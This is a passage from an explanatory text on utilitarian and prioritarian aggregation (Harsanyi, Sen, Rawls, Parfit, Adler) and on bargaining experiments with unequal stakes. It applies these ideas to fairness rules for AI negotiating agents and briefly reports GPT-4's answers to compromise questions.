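Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick added up people's wellbeing but gave little argument for doing so. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for it in the 1950s. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains both with very little mathematics.

Harsanyi holds that the morally better option is the one an impartial observer would rationally prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer with an equal chance of being either child can expect a wellbeing of 15 in the city and 17 in the suburb, so an observer who maximises expected wellbeing would choose the suburb. Because the chances are equal, the option with the highest expected wellbeing is always the one with the highest total.

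The other argument needs no observer. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved what people now call the aggregation theorem. In its modern form, it has these premises:

- What is better for each person follows expected utility theory, so we can give outcomes numbers, called utilities, and rank gambles by their average utility.
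- What is morally better follows expected utility theory too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This is the Pareto principle applied to prospects.

To see how addition follows, give each child a utility scale from 0 for that child's worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let W(p, q) be the moral value of an outcome that has utility p for one child and q for the other, and set W(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads leads to (p, q) and tails to (0, 0). In the "apart" toss, heads leads to (p, 0) and tails to (0, q). Each child has the same prospects in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good. Moral value is also an average over the possible outcomes, so

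½W(p, q) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(p, 0) + ½W(0, q),

and therefore W(p, q) = W(p, 0) + W(0, q).

The utility scale is defined so that getting p for certain is as good for a child as a probability p of the best outcome. If the other child stays at 0 in both cases, the Pareto principle makes the two prospects morally equal as well, so W(p, 0) is p times W(1, 0). Likewise, W(0, q) is q times W(0, 1). Moral value is therefore a weighted sum, vp + wq, where v is W(1, 0) and w is W(0, 1).

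The theorem does not determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights by adding the principle that it makes no moral difference which person has which level of wellbeing. This principle requires comparing wellbeing between people.

Egalitarians have a good reason to reject the step with the two coins. Suppose p and q are both 1. The "together" toss always leaves the children equal, while the "apart" toss always leaves one with everything and the other with nothing. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the "together" toss, although neither child has any reason to.

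In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that moral value is an average over outcomes. Suppose a parent has one treat that can't be divided, and giving it to either child would be equally good. On this premise, tossing a coin for the treat is no better than handing it to one of them, but many people think the toss is fairer. The same problem arose in the Clean Up game, where the agents' summed reward gave no reason to draw lots for the cleaning.

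### Whether the theorem is about wellbeing

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The theorem adds up utilities, which represent how people should choose among gambles, while utilitarians want to add up wellbeing. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, utility is the square root of wellbeing. Two people at 5 each then have the same total wellbeing as one at 10 and one at 0, but their utilities add up to 4.47 rather than 3.16. An observer who maximises the sum of these utilities satisfies every premise of the theorem and is a prioritarian.

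John Weymark added that the linear form is itself a convention. The squares of the utilities, for instance, could represent the same preferences, and moral value would then no longer be a plain sum of those numbers.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to close the gap. They start with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total wellbeing, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that the wellbeing numbers must then also work as utilities, and that anyone else who meets the conditions must maximise a weighted sum of them. But the assumption excludes the square-root case, so the result won't persuade a prioritarian. Fleurbaey and Mongin present it as an answer to Sen rather than as a proof of utilitarianism.

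Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks the dispute is mostly about words. If someone says one box is twice the size of another, they could mean height or volume, and nothing about the boxes settles which. Greaves suggests that "wellbeing" was similarly vague before decision theory, and that Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise using gambles. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but still finds no compelling moral reason to measure wellbeing this way.

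Even if Sen is right, the theorem implies that attitudes to risk and to inequality go together. If it would be unwise for one person to stake 5 units of wellbeing on a coin toss between 10 and 0, then it is also worse for one person to have 10 and another 0 than for both to have 5. If the gamble is no worse than keeping the 5, then the unequal division is no worse than the equal one. A developer who infers users' payoffs from their choices among gambles may therefore be discounting large gains before adding the payoffs up.

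### Rawls and the worst position

People in Rawls's original position also choose without knowing who they are. But in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls doesn't let them assume an equal chance of being anyone. Without probabilities, he argues, they should choose the set of principles under which the worst position is best. This leads to the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. Nagel illustrates how strong the principle is with an example in which Rawls would make a thousand poor people somewhat better off rather than make two thousand middle-class people considerably better off.

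Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, answers with a choice between two jobs. One is tedious and badly paid, in New York, where you live. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago, and the plane you would take there might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so under it you would stay in New York however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi argues that following maximin in the original position amounts to assuming that you will almost certainly be the worst-off person in society.

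But Rawls reserves maximin for choices in which people have no usable probabilities, can secure an acceptable minimum, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable, so he didn't recommend it for catching planes. Harsanyi has a better example that doesn't depend on probabilities. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. If the drug must go to whoever is worse off, the patient with cancer gets it.

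Rawls can again reply that his principles are for a society's institutions, not for a doctor with one dose. This reply protects his theory, but a developer who accepts it can't cite the theory as a reason to train agents to maximize the minimum share, because a negotiating agent is much more like the doctor than like a constitution.

Nagel questions why either side should let what people would choose in ignorance decide what is right. The number of people in each position counts only if the choosers assume they have an equal chance of being anyone. Utilitarians and egalitarians disagree about whether numbers should count, so choosing one version of the veil over another can't settle the question. Experimenters have put real people behind artificial veils, but their choices can't settle it either.

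Nagel finds it more reasonable to prioritize a large improvement for someone slightly better off over a tiny one for someone worse off, so he does not defend strict maximin. By that standard, the parent shouldn't choose the city if it would raise the disabled child only from 9 to 9.01.

### Levelling down

Parfit's main objection to egalitarianism, which he calls the levelling-down objection, concerns cases in which equality helps nobody. Suppose some people are blind and others can see, and a disaster then blinds those who can see. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it this way must be an improvement in one respect, even though it made some people much worse off and nobody better off. Parfit finds that hard to believe.

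The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, accepts the consequence. He thinks that a world where only some are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he wouldn't blind anybody, because "equality is not all that matters." Parfit (2012) denies that this is enough, because a moral theory can imply the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

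A parent who cared only about the gap between the children would do best to make the healthy child as miserable as the other. This kind of levelling down is also a practical danger for software agents, like the ones in Clean Up that stopped eating.

Parfit suspects that many people who call themselves egalitarians actually hold the priority view, which he states as "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." If treating the disabled child would be just as urgent without a healthy sibling, the urgency comes from the child's own condition rather than from the comparison. Parfit compares being worse off to being high on a mountain, where people would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. On this view, blinding the sighted is not an improvement in any respect.

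### Putting a number on priority

Economists have long noted that an extra dollar usually does a rich person less good than a poor one. Parfit's idea is that wellbeing itself has diminishing moral importance. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed this into a general method for judging policies. For each person, take lifetime wellbeing w, apply a function g that always rises but rises ever more slowly, and add up the results:

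g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

A common choice for g is the family with the inequality-aversion parameter a. We applied this family earlier to the gains from a deal, and here we apply it to how well people's lives go.

The raw scores are hard to interpret, but in 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced a way to convert them into ordinary units. His equally distributed equivalent is the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. At a = 1, for example, 25 and 9 are as good as 15 each, because 25 × 9 = 15 × 15. The average is 17, so someone who gives the worse off this much priority would give up to 2 units per child to remove the inequality. The table shows the equivalents for the two children.

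| a | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 15 | 17 | Suburb |
| 1 (product) | 14.1 | 15 | Suburb |
| 2 | 13.3 | 13.2 | City |
| Infinity (minimum) | 10 | 9 | City |

The city scores higher only if a is above about 1.9. Choosing it therefore takes more inequality aversion than the product has, which might surprise many people who sympathise with Nagel's parent. They could reject Parfit's figures, since Nagel gives none. A smaller benefit from the suburb would lower the threshold.

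Unlike maximin, this method takes account of how many people benefit. If the parent has a second healthy child, who would also be at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, the equivalents at a = 2 become 15 and 15.7, and the suburb wins. Nagel says that a third child would leave the urgency of helping the disabled child unchanged. That is still true here in that each unit for the disabled child has the same weight, but the third child's gain from the suburb now also weighs against it. Later in the same lecture, Nagel admits that he finds it very hard to believe that numbers never count.

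### One person's risk and two people's lives

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve published an influential objection to the priority view in 2009. It depends on the difference between one person who faces a risk and two people whose interests conflict.

Suppose a woman is equally likely to develop a severe illness, which would put her wellbeing at 10, or a mild one, which would put it at 40. Before she knows which she will get, she has to choose between a treatment that adds 5 if the illness is severe and one that adds 5 if it is mild. Her expected wellbeing is 27.5 with either treatment, so it seems reasonable for her, or a stranger choosing on her behalf, to be indifferent. Now suppose there are two people, one certain to be at 10 and the other certain to be at 40, and the stranger can add 5 to either. Here it seems better to help the person at 10.

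The priority view can't explain the difference if we apply it to final outcomes. At a = 1, it favours the treatment for the bad illness in both cases, because 15 × 40 is more than 10 × 45. It would favour that treatment even if the other treatment added 10 and so raised the woman's expected wellbeing to 30. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the view ignores the separateness of persons. The woman can accept a risk of a worse outcome in return for a chance of a better one, but a benefit to someone else doesn't compensate the person at 10.

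A prioritarian can reply by applying the function to each person's expected wellbeing instead. The woman's two treatments then tie when each adds 5, and the person who is certain to be at 10 still has priority over the one at 40. But this version also has an awkward result. If a coin toss will put one of two people at 40 and the other at 10, each has an expected wellbeing of 25, so the toss counts as no worse than giving both 25, even though one of them is sure to end up at 10.

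Adler applies the function to final outcomes and accepts that it can rank an option lower even when that option gives everyone better prospects. This position is easiest to defend in the coin toss case. We know that someone will be badly off, and we would give that person priority if we knew who it was, so not knowing is a poor reason to withhold it. The position is harder to defend when the woman is the only person affected.

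Both versions reject a premise of Harsanyi's argument. Adler's gives up the Pareto principle for prospects, and the version that uses expectations gives up expected utility theory for moral value. A prioritarian who keeps all of Harsanyi's premises has to say that the woman should be cautious about her own wellbeing too, and so shouldn't have been indifferent.

### A thousand dollars

The function matters less than what we apply it to. Suppose two agents can make a deal that brings in $1,000, and their principals have no other use for the opportunity. One principal owns $10,000 and the other owns $100,000.

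| What the agents maximise | To the poorer | To the richer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of money | Any amount | The rest |
| Product of gains | $500 | $500 |
| Smallest gain | $500 | $500 |
| Sum of logarithms of final wealth | $1,000 | $0 |
| Smallest final wealth | $1,000 | $0 |

The second and fourth rows use the same function, since maximizing a product is equivalent to maximizing a sum of logarithms. The product of gains measures from the moment of the deal, when neither principal has gained anything, so it treats them alike. When the function is applied to final wealth, an extra dollar at first counts ten times as much for the poorer principal, and it would keep counting for more until that principal had received $90,000. The Nash product therefore penalizes unequal gains but gives no priority to the worse off.

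A utilitarian can also choose the fourth row. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, total wellbeing is the sum of the logarithms of the two principals' wealth. Maximizing that sum gives the poorer principal everything, because the money does that person more good. A prioritarian would also give that person's wellbeing extra weight.

Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of final wealth can mean choosing a much smaller surplus. If the only deals on offer are $100 for the poorer principal or $900 for the richer one, the sum is higher with the $100, because it increases the poorer principal's wealth by 1%, while the $900 would increase the richer one's by 0.9%.

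Nagel and Adler give priority to people whose lives as a whole go worse, rather than to those who end up with less wealth, and a single deal gives an agent almost no information about that. The principal with $10,000 may be a law student about to earn a high salary, and the one with $100,000 may be a retired nurse who has to live on it for twenty years. If the principal is a company, it has no wellbeing, and the owner of a struggling bakery may be richer than most of the supermarket's shareholders.

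Parfit shows that giving priority to urgent needs, which an agent could observe more easily, is a different principle from giving priority to the worse off. Suppose we can either slightly relieve a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich or give the same number of poor people seaside holidays, which would benefit them more than the relief would benefit the rich. Someone who puts pain first will help the rich, even though they are better off. Parfit doesn't find this absurd.

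How strongly a person wants something is no better a guide to the strength of their claim to other people's help. Nagel quotes the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who notes that a man might go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. His claim to help with the monument still isn't as strong as his claim to help with getting enough to eat would be. An agent that infers its principal's payoffs from what the principal would sacrifice can't distinguish between these two claims.

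Agents that act separately can also overshoot. If 200 agents each see that one person has $10,000 and another has $100,000, and each awards $1,000 to the poorer person, that person ends up with $210,000 while the other still has $100,000. Every agent followed the rule correctly with the information it had. Sharing up-to-date balances would fix this, but people would have to disclose their finances to every counterpart, and the rich would have a reason to hide theirs.

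### Leaving it to taxes

In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that redistribution should be left to income tax and benefits rather than legal rules, such as those that set how much compensation a court awards. The same reasoning applies to bargaining agents.

Suppose agents throughout an economy favour whichever principal is poorer, so that earning an extra $1,000 costs a person about $50 in worse deals. This discourages work just as a 5% tax would. But it also leads agents to choose wasteful deals, such as one that gives the poorer party $100 over one that gives the richer party $900. The government could instead introduce the 5% tax, give the money to the poor, and let agents choose the most productive deals. People would have the same incentive to work, and deals would produce more in total, so in principle everyone could be better off.

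When the agents only divide a fixed $1,000, no deal is wasteful, but a principal who gets nothing has no reason to take part. If agents always gave the whole surplus to the poorer side, richer people would look for other rich people to trade with, and the poor would lose deals that could have brought them $500.

An obvious objection is that Kaplow and Shavell compare a redistributive rule with a tax that a government could introduce but may never introduce, in which case the poor receive no transfer. Boadway and Bruce (1984) similarly acknowledge that perfectly competitive markets combined with lump-sum redistribution, meaning transfers that don't depend on anything people do, could in principle reach the best distribution, but that neither is likely to exist in practice. Without the transfers, the market's own weights remain, and an agent that adds up dollars uses the same weights. Argenziano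 and Gilboa, in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, describe them as "one dollar one vote", as opposed to one person one vote.

Others have questioned whether income tax is always the better tool even when governments use it. Chris Sanchirico pointed out in 2000 that people differ in ways that income doesn't reveal, and that a legal rule can sometimes take these differences into account. Two people with the same salary pay the same tax, even if one spends half that salary on treatment for a disability. Christine Jolls argued in 1998 that people may notice a tax more readily than a legal rule's effect on their future income, in which case the rule discourages work less. Her argument could hold for a small bias in an agent's deals, but probably not for one that takes the whole $1,000.

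Taxes also redistribute only within countries. If one principal lives in Norway and the other in Malawi, no government taxes both, and foreign aid is a poor substitute. Agents that bargain across borders could reach people whom no tax system helps, but only if the richer side has a reason to use the agents. A developer could provide one by leaving each principal a worthwhile gain, for example $700 for the poorer and $300 for the richer. Those figures don't follow from any theorem in this literature, and the developer would have to defend them to customers on both sides.

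## Bargaining experiments with unequal stakes

Experiments can partly show whether customers on both sides would accept a division such as $700 and $300. Since the 1970s, researchers have given pairs of people something to divide and recorded what they agree to. The most useful experiments give the two people different stakes, because most rules give an even split when the stakes are equal.

### Lottery tickets for prizes of different sizes

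Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its owner a 1% chance of winning their own prize. In the most informative games, one person could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. Each pair exchanged typed messages and offers anonymously at computer terminals. If they didn't agree in time, neither won anything.

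An experimenter usually can't observe the utilities in Nash's theory. If two people split $100 into $67 and $33, the theory may be wrong, or the second person may be more risk-averse. If they divide lottery tickets instead, each person either wins a prize or wins nothing. We can set the utility of winning at 1 and of winning nothing at 0. A 40% chance of winning then has a utility of 0.4 by definition, however much the person dislikes risk. A person's share of the tickets therefore equals their utility, as long as they care only about their own winnings.

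Each person can get anything from 0 to 100 tickets, so they are in the same position, and both the Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule give them 50 each. The prizes affect only the unit of utility, so under scale invariance the prediction is the same whether or not the players know each other's prizes. People who think in dollars might divide the tickets differently.

| What the pair does | Tickets for the $1.25 prize | Tickets for the $3.75 prize | Expected winnings, in cents | Total |
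|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected money | 0 | 100 | 0 and 375 | 375 |
| Splits the tickets evenly | 50 | 50 | 62.5 and 187.5 | 250 |
| Equalises expected money | 75 | 25 | 93.75 and 93.75 | 187.5 |

In eight pairs, each person knew only their own prize, and their shares differed by 2.5 tickets on average. In eleven other pairs, both people knew both prizes, and the person with the smaller prize got 34.6 more tickets on average, a split of roughly 67 to 33. Individual agreements varied widely, but the average was about two thirds of the way from equal tickets to equal expected money. This moved the pairs away from the division with the highest total expected money.

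The even splits among the less informed pairs fit Nash's theory, but also the simpler explanation that people equalise whatever they can see. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, tested this with 46 pairs who divided chips worth a few cents. In some games, player 1 had to give up two chips for each chip player 2 received, so Nash's rule gave player 1 about 75 chips and player 2 about 37. Pairs who didn't know what each other's chips were worth mostly took 50 each instead. When one player's chips were worth three times as much and both players knew it, 37 of the 41 Pareto-optimal agreements lay between equal chips and equal money.

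Most pairs accepted an unequal split when equality would have helped neither player. In another of the researchers' games, player 1 could have up to 60 lottery tickets and player 2 up to 30, regardless of the other's share. Seventeen of 19 pairs agreed on 60 and 30, and only one chose 30 each. The 17 pairs followed the modified egalitarian rule, which doesn't waste possible gains.

### Who knows about the larger prize

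In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) raised the prizes to $20 and $5 and varied which players knew both. They also varied whether this was common knowledge, as Roth and Schoumaker (1982) explain in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*. Half the pairs learned who knew what, while the others heard only that their opponent might or might not know their prize. For the players to have equal expected winnings, the $5 player would need 80 tickets.

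The agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew about the $20 prize. Crawford (2013) reports in *Behavioural Economics* that agreements clustered around 50–50 when that player didn't know, and moved more than halfway towards 80–20 when that player did. Even when the $5 players knew that their opponents had seen both prizes, the $20 players usually refused to reveal theirs. Many $5 players typed that they suspected unfair treatment, but most settled for 50 tickets.

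*Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, gives the share of pairs that failed to agree and so won nothing.

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The worst case paired a player with a $5 prize, who knew both prizes, with a player with a $20 prize, who didn't know the other's. The smaller prize gave the $5 player a reason to ask for more than half, but the $20 player may have seen the request as greed.

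Information about an unfamiliar currency had no such effect in an experiment that Roth, Malouf and Murnighan published in 1981. Players who knew how many chips were in the other's prize, but not what the chips were worth, still split the lottery tickets about evenly. They could have made the same arguments about chips that others made about dollars, but they didn't treat chips as a measure of who was getting more.

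These results are a problem for a developer who wants to learn a fair division from the deals people make. An agent that imitates these deals will give the other side more when it knows the stakes and less when it doesn't, and will learn to keep its own principal's stakes secret. The shift towards equal money also shouldn't be interpreted as priority for the worse off. The $5 player had the smaller prize, but the experimenters didn't ask which player was poorer.

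### A dollar, a cap and sixty poker chips

Roth's bargainers were anonymous, but Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, seated 30 pairs of male undergraduates across a table from each other. They tested Nash's conditions on ten pairs at a time.

The first ten pairs each split a dollar equally. The next ten also had a dollar to divide, but one player in each pair could take no more than 60 cents. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give that player 37.5 cents and the other 62.5, because it divides the money in proportion to the most each could gain. All ten pairs still split the dollar equally, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires.

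The last ten pairs in Nydegger and Owen's experiment divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. Under Nash's rule, each player gets 30 chips, so one earns 60 cents and the other 30. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so both earned 40 cents. Nydegger and Owen conclude that people compare their own gains with others' gains, a comparison that Nash's conditions exclude.

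The equal division earned each pair 80 cents, but giving all the chips to the first player would have earned them $1.20. A side payment could then have left each player with 60 cents. The researchers neither allowed nor mentioned side payments, and no participant suggested one. The experiment shows that people will give up a third of the total for equality when they can't share it afterwards. It doesn't show that they would object to maximising the total if they could share it.

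The players may have been unanimous partly because they bargained face to face. Few people like asking a stranger for more than half that way, and Roth and Malouf found much more variation among anonymous players.

### Learning to follow a rule

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, studied whether people could learn to follow different rules in the same game. The 252 students played in groups of 12 and changed partners after every round. Each player demanded a number of lottery tickets without seeing the other's demand. If the demands were compatible, both players got what they demanded, and otherwise they got nothing. Player 1 could get up to 10 tickets and player 2 up to 5, and everyone played each role about half the time.

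In the first ten rounds, the students practised against computer opponents that gradually settled on the division given by one of four rules. They then played 40 rounds against each other. The table for the main experiment, with 192 students, shows how many tickets the groups' median demands were from the practised division at the start and end of those 40 rounds.

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Distance at start | Distance at end |
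|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Nash product | 8.4 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Sum | 9.9 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 0.98 | 1.55 |

The division with the highest sum was the hardest to establish. The students came within 0.16 of it by the end of practice, but left it almost as soon as they faced each other. In the long run, though, the groups that had practised equal gains drifted further from their rule than these students did.

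In both cases the students drifted towards the Nash product, and the design of the game helps to explain why. Two demands that added up to slightly too much still had some chance of success. At the division with the highest sum, player 2 has only 2.1 tickets to lose and so risks little by asking for slightly more, while player 1 has 9.9 at stake and good reason to ask for less. At equal gains, player 1 can take nearly 0.8 tickets more if player 2 gives up 0.2. Nash had shown that in a game like this, only demands close to the highest product are stable. The students' move away from the highest-sum division is therefore weak evidence that they thought it unfair.

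Because the students switched roles, they would have done best by maximizing the sum of their tickets. This would have given each of them an average of 6 tickets per round, compared with 5.65 under the Nash product and 4.1 under equal gains. Self-interested players couldn't keep to it, because each could do slightly better in a given round by deviating. Rewarding both sides for the total would remove that temptation, as it would in the prisoner's dilemma. But a developer who trains only one of the agents can't do this, and the other side may exploit an agent that sticks to maximizing the sum.

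After the last round, the researchers asked what amount would be fair for each player. The median answer in each group closely matched what that group had ended up demanding, although individual answers varied much more. Only 89 of the 252 students (35%) said that people ought to play fair in this kind of situation, and the rest considered it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power they had. People who have just bargained may therefore call a division fair because they have become used to it.

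Roth and Schoumaker also found that experience could sustain different divisions. One player in each game could win $40 and the other $10. Players first played 15 games against a computer that they believed was another person. Some learned to expect an even split of the tickets, and others about 80 tickets for the player with the smaller prize. When they later played each other and could see their opponents' records, players with different expectations still got different payoffs.

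### Refusing a small share

In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent.

Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders reject low offers much more often, and in many experiments they reject about half of those below 20%. Rejection leaves both players with nothing, so these responders give up money to prevent a division they dislike.

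Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected only one of 21 offers, although most were low. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected even some offers of more than half. The researchers link this to a local custom in which accepting a large gift creates a debt. Offers were generally higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family. A developer therefore can't assume that people in general reject offers at the same rate as American students.

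Rejections also depend on what else the proposer could have offered. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) tested an offer that gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2. When the proposer could have offered 5 each, 44% of responders rejected it. When the only alternative was to keep all 10, 9% did.

In the supermarket and bakery example, deal X gives the supermarket 9 and the bakery 1, while deal Y gives them 5 and 4. If the bakery always accepts Y but refuses X with probability r, the expected total is 9 for Y and 10(1 − r) for X. X has the lower expected total if the bakery refuses it more than one time in ten. Laboratory responders refuse a tenth of the surplus far more often than that, and the supermarket could clearly have offered something fairer. A developer can therefore keep the sum of gains as the training target and still train the supermarket's agent to offer Y, provided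 that the training includes counterparties who sometimes refuse deals.

This argument is weaker when the stakes are high. Most experiments involve a few dollars. When Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) offered sums worth months of income in villages in India, people rejected hardly any low offers. A bakery that needs the contract may not refuse either. If a developer trains the bakery's agent to accept any positive gain, X never fails, and the sum favours X again. The bakery's willingness to refuse protected it, so a developer who trains an agent to lose that willingness is also making a choice about distribution.

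The bakery also has to know how much there is to divide to judge whether an offer is unfair. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reports an ultimatum game between buyers and sellers. When both knew the amount, the buyer's share was on average 10 percentage points larger than the seller's, counting rejected offers as no difference. When either side didn't know, the gap was about 20 points.

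### Equality against the total in free bargaining

In the ultimatum game, the amount of money is fixed, so an even split doesn't reduce the total. *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) tested games in which choosing equal payoffs meant a smaller total. In the experiment, 112 people played 22 games, for a total of 1,224 negotiations. Each pair had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three contracts, without side payments. The next table shows the games in which pairs chose between an equal contract and one that gave 40 points to one player and 120 to the other. Each row covers 56 pairs.

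| Points each under the equal contract | Chose equal | Chose 40 and 120 | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 70 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 60 | 64% | 30% | 5% |
| 50 | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| 40 | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| 30 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The unequal contract has the larger sum in every row except the first, where the sums are equal. It has the larger Nash product from 60 downwards, and the larger minimum only at 30. Most pairs switched contracts between 60 and 50, so they put more weight on equality than maximising the Nash product would, and less than maximising the minimum would.

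An inequality-aversion parameter a of 3, or any other value between about 2.5 and 3.9, predicts the more common agreement in all eleven games with two contracts. The sum gets three of these games wrong, and the product and the minimum get two wrong each. But this doesn't make 3 the right value for an agent, because the agreements reflect both players' ideas of fairness and the power of the player who would get 40 to block the unequal contract.

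The pairs accepted inequality much more readily when both players gained from it. When the choice was between 50 each and a contract with 60 and 240, 55 of 56 pairs took the unequal contract, and the other pair failed to agree. The poorer player accepted a fifth of the total, a share many people reject in the ultimatum game, but here the only alternative was worse for both players. Similarly, responders in Falk's experiment seldom rejected a low offer when the proposer's only alternative was to offer even less.

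Adding a third contract made equality more popular. When the players could choose 50 each or 40 and 120, 32% of pairs chose equality. When they could also choose 120 and 40, the share rose to 46%, probably because the equal contract now looked like a compromise. The increase violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Nydegger and Owen's pairs had satisfied. Galeotti and colleagues consider that earlier test weak, because an even split of the dollar was both equal and as large in total as any other division.

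Many pairs who faced two mirror-image contracts played rock-paper-scissors in the chat to decide who would get the larger share. The result wasn't binding, but losers almost always accepted it. Pairs hardly ever played rock-paper-scissors when there was only one unequal contract.

The gains from such a draw can be large. In one game, players could choose among three contracts, which gave them 50 points each, 40 and 240, or 240 and 40. A fair draw between the two unequal contracts would have given each player 140 points on average. Yet 36% of pairs chose 50 each and 13% reached no agreement, so pairs earned an average of 64% of the possible total. Two software agents could run the draw instantly and make the result binding, but they would first need to know whether their principals would accept an even chance of 40 or 240 in place of a certain 50.

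## Surveys and votes on the rule an AI should follow

People who bargain for themselves want a good deal as well as a fair one, so their agreements are weak evidence of what they think is fair. To get better evidence, researchers have asked people who have nothing at stake, or who don't yet know what they have at stake. They have also let people try different rules and vote for the one they prefer.

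### The best compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to advise an imaginary health department. Each question described three groups of people and three proposals, and asked which proposal was the best compromise. The proposals shortened waiting times or journeys, cut the cost of a visit, or added years of life.

In one question, a proposal cut the average cost of a visit by $51 for each of three groups, while another cut it by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third. The unequal proposal had the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the equal one had the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). The remaining proposal was worse on both measures.

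The main test used 18 questions on which the sum and the product conflict. When participants saw only the numbers, they followed the product in 116 of 216 answers (54%) and the sum in 37 (17%). In the other 63, they chose the proposal that neither rule recommends, which suggests that many people found the numbers hard to follow. On questions where the two rules agreed, participants chose the proposal that both recommended in only 56 of 132 answers.

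Other participants also saw charts. In the sum chart, the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area, and in the product chart, the proposal with the highest product filled the largest box. Depending on which charts participants saw, 145 to 165 of the 216 answers followed the product and 24 to 38 followed the sum. Even among people who saw only the sum chart, far more answers followed the product than the sum, so they weren't just picking the biggest shape.

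Every outcome in these questions was 1, 51 or 101. With three groups of equal size, the sum and the product can therefore conflict, apart from ties, only when one proposal gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third, and another gives 51 to all three. The main test repeats this one choice many times. It shows that most people won't leave one group with almost nothing in order to raise the total by a third. It doesn't show that they prefer the product in particular, because a rule that maximises the minimum would also select the equal proposal, as would any rule with an inequality-aversion parameter above about 0.47.

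Moore and colleagues also asked a second set of questions that separates the rules better, with outcomes drawn at random between 1 and 101. People again favoured the product over the sum, and they also favoured it over the minimum and over a sum with a penalty for gaps between the groups. They preferred the product to the penalised sum at every penalty weight where the two rules conflicted. At two of the weights tested, the rules never conflicted, so people may have been following either.

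The researchers selected questions on which the rules conflict, and such questions can be rare. Maximizing the sum and maximizing the product gave different answers in 162 of the 19,657 possible questions with outcomes of 1, 51 and 101 (under 1%), and in about 17% of the random ones. Negotiating agents will probably meet conflicts more often. When there are only three proposals, one of them is often best under both rules. But an agent that can adjust a price or a delivery date in small steps has a range of Pareto-optimal deals, and the one with the highest sum usually differs from the one with the highest product, as it did for Bill and Jack.

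The word "compromise" may also have favored the product, because it suggests that every group should get something. More people might have followed the sum if the question had asked which proposal would do the most good. The questions also didn't describe the groups' circumstances, so participants couldn't tell whether the group that saved $1 was poor or already paid almost nothing. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about whether people would give priority to the worse off.

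### What language models choose

Moore and colleagues put the same questions to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its answers favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people's did. But in the main set, when the same proposal was best under both rules, GPT-4 mostly chose it no more often than chance.

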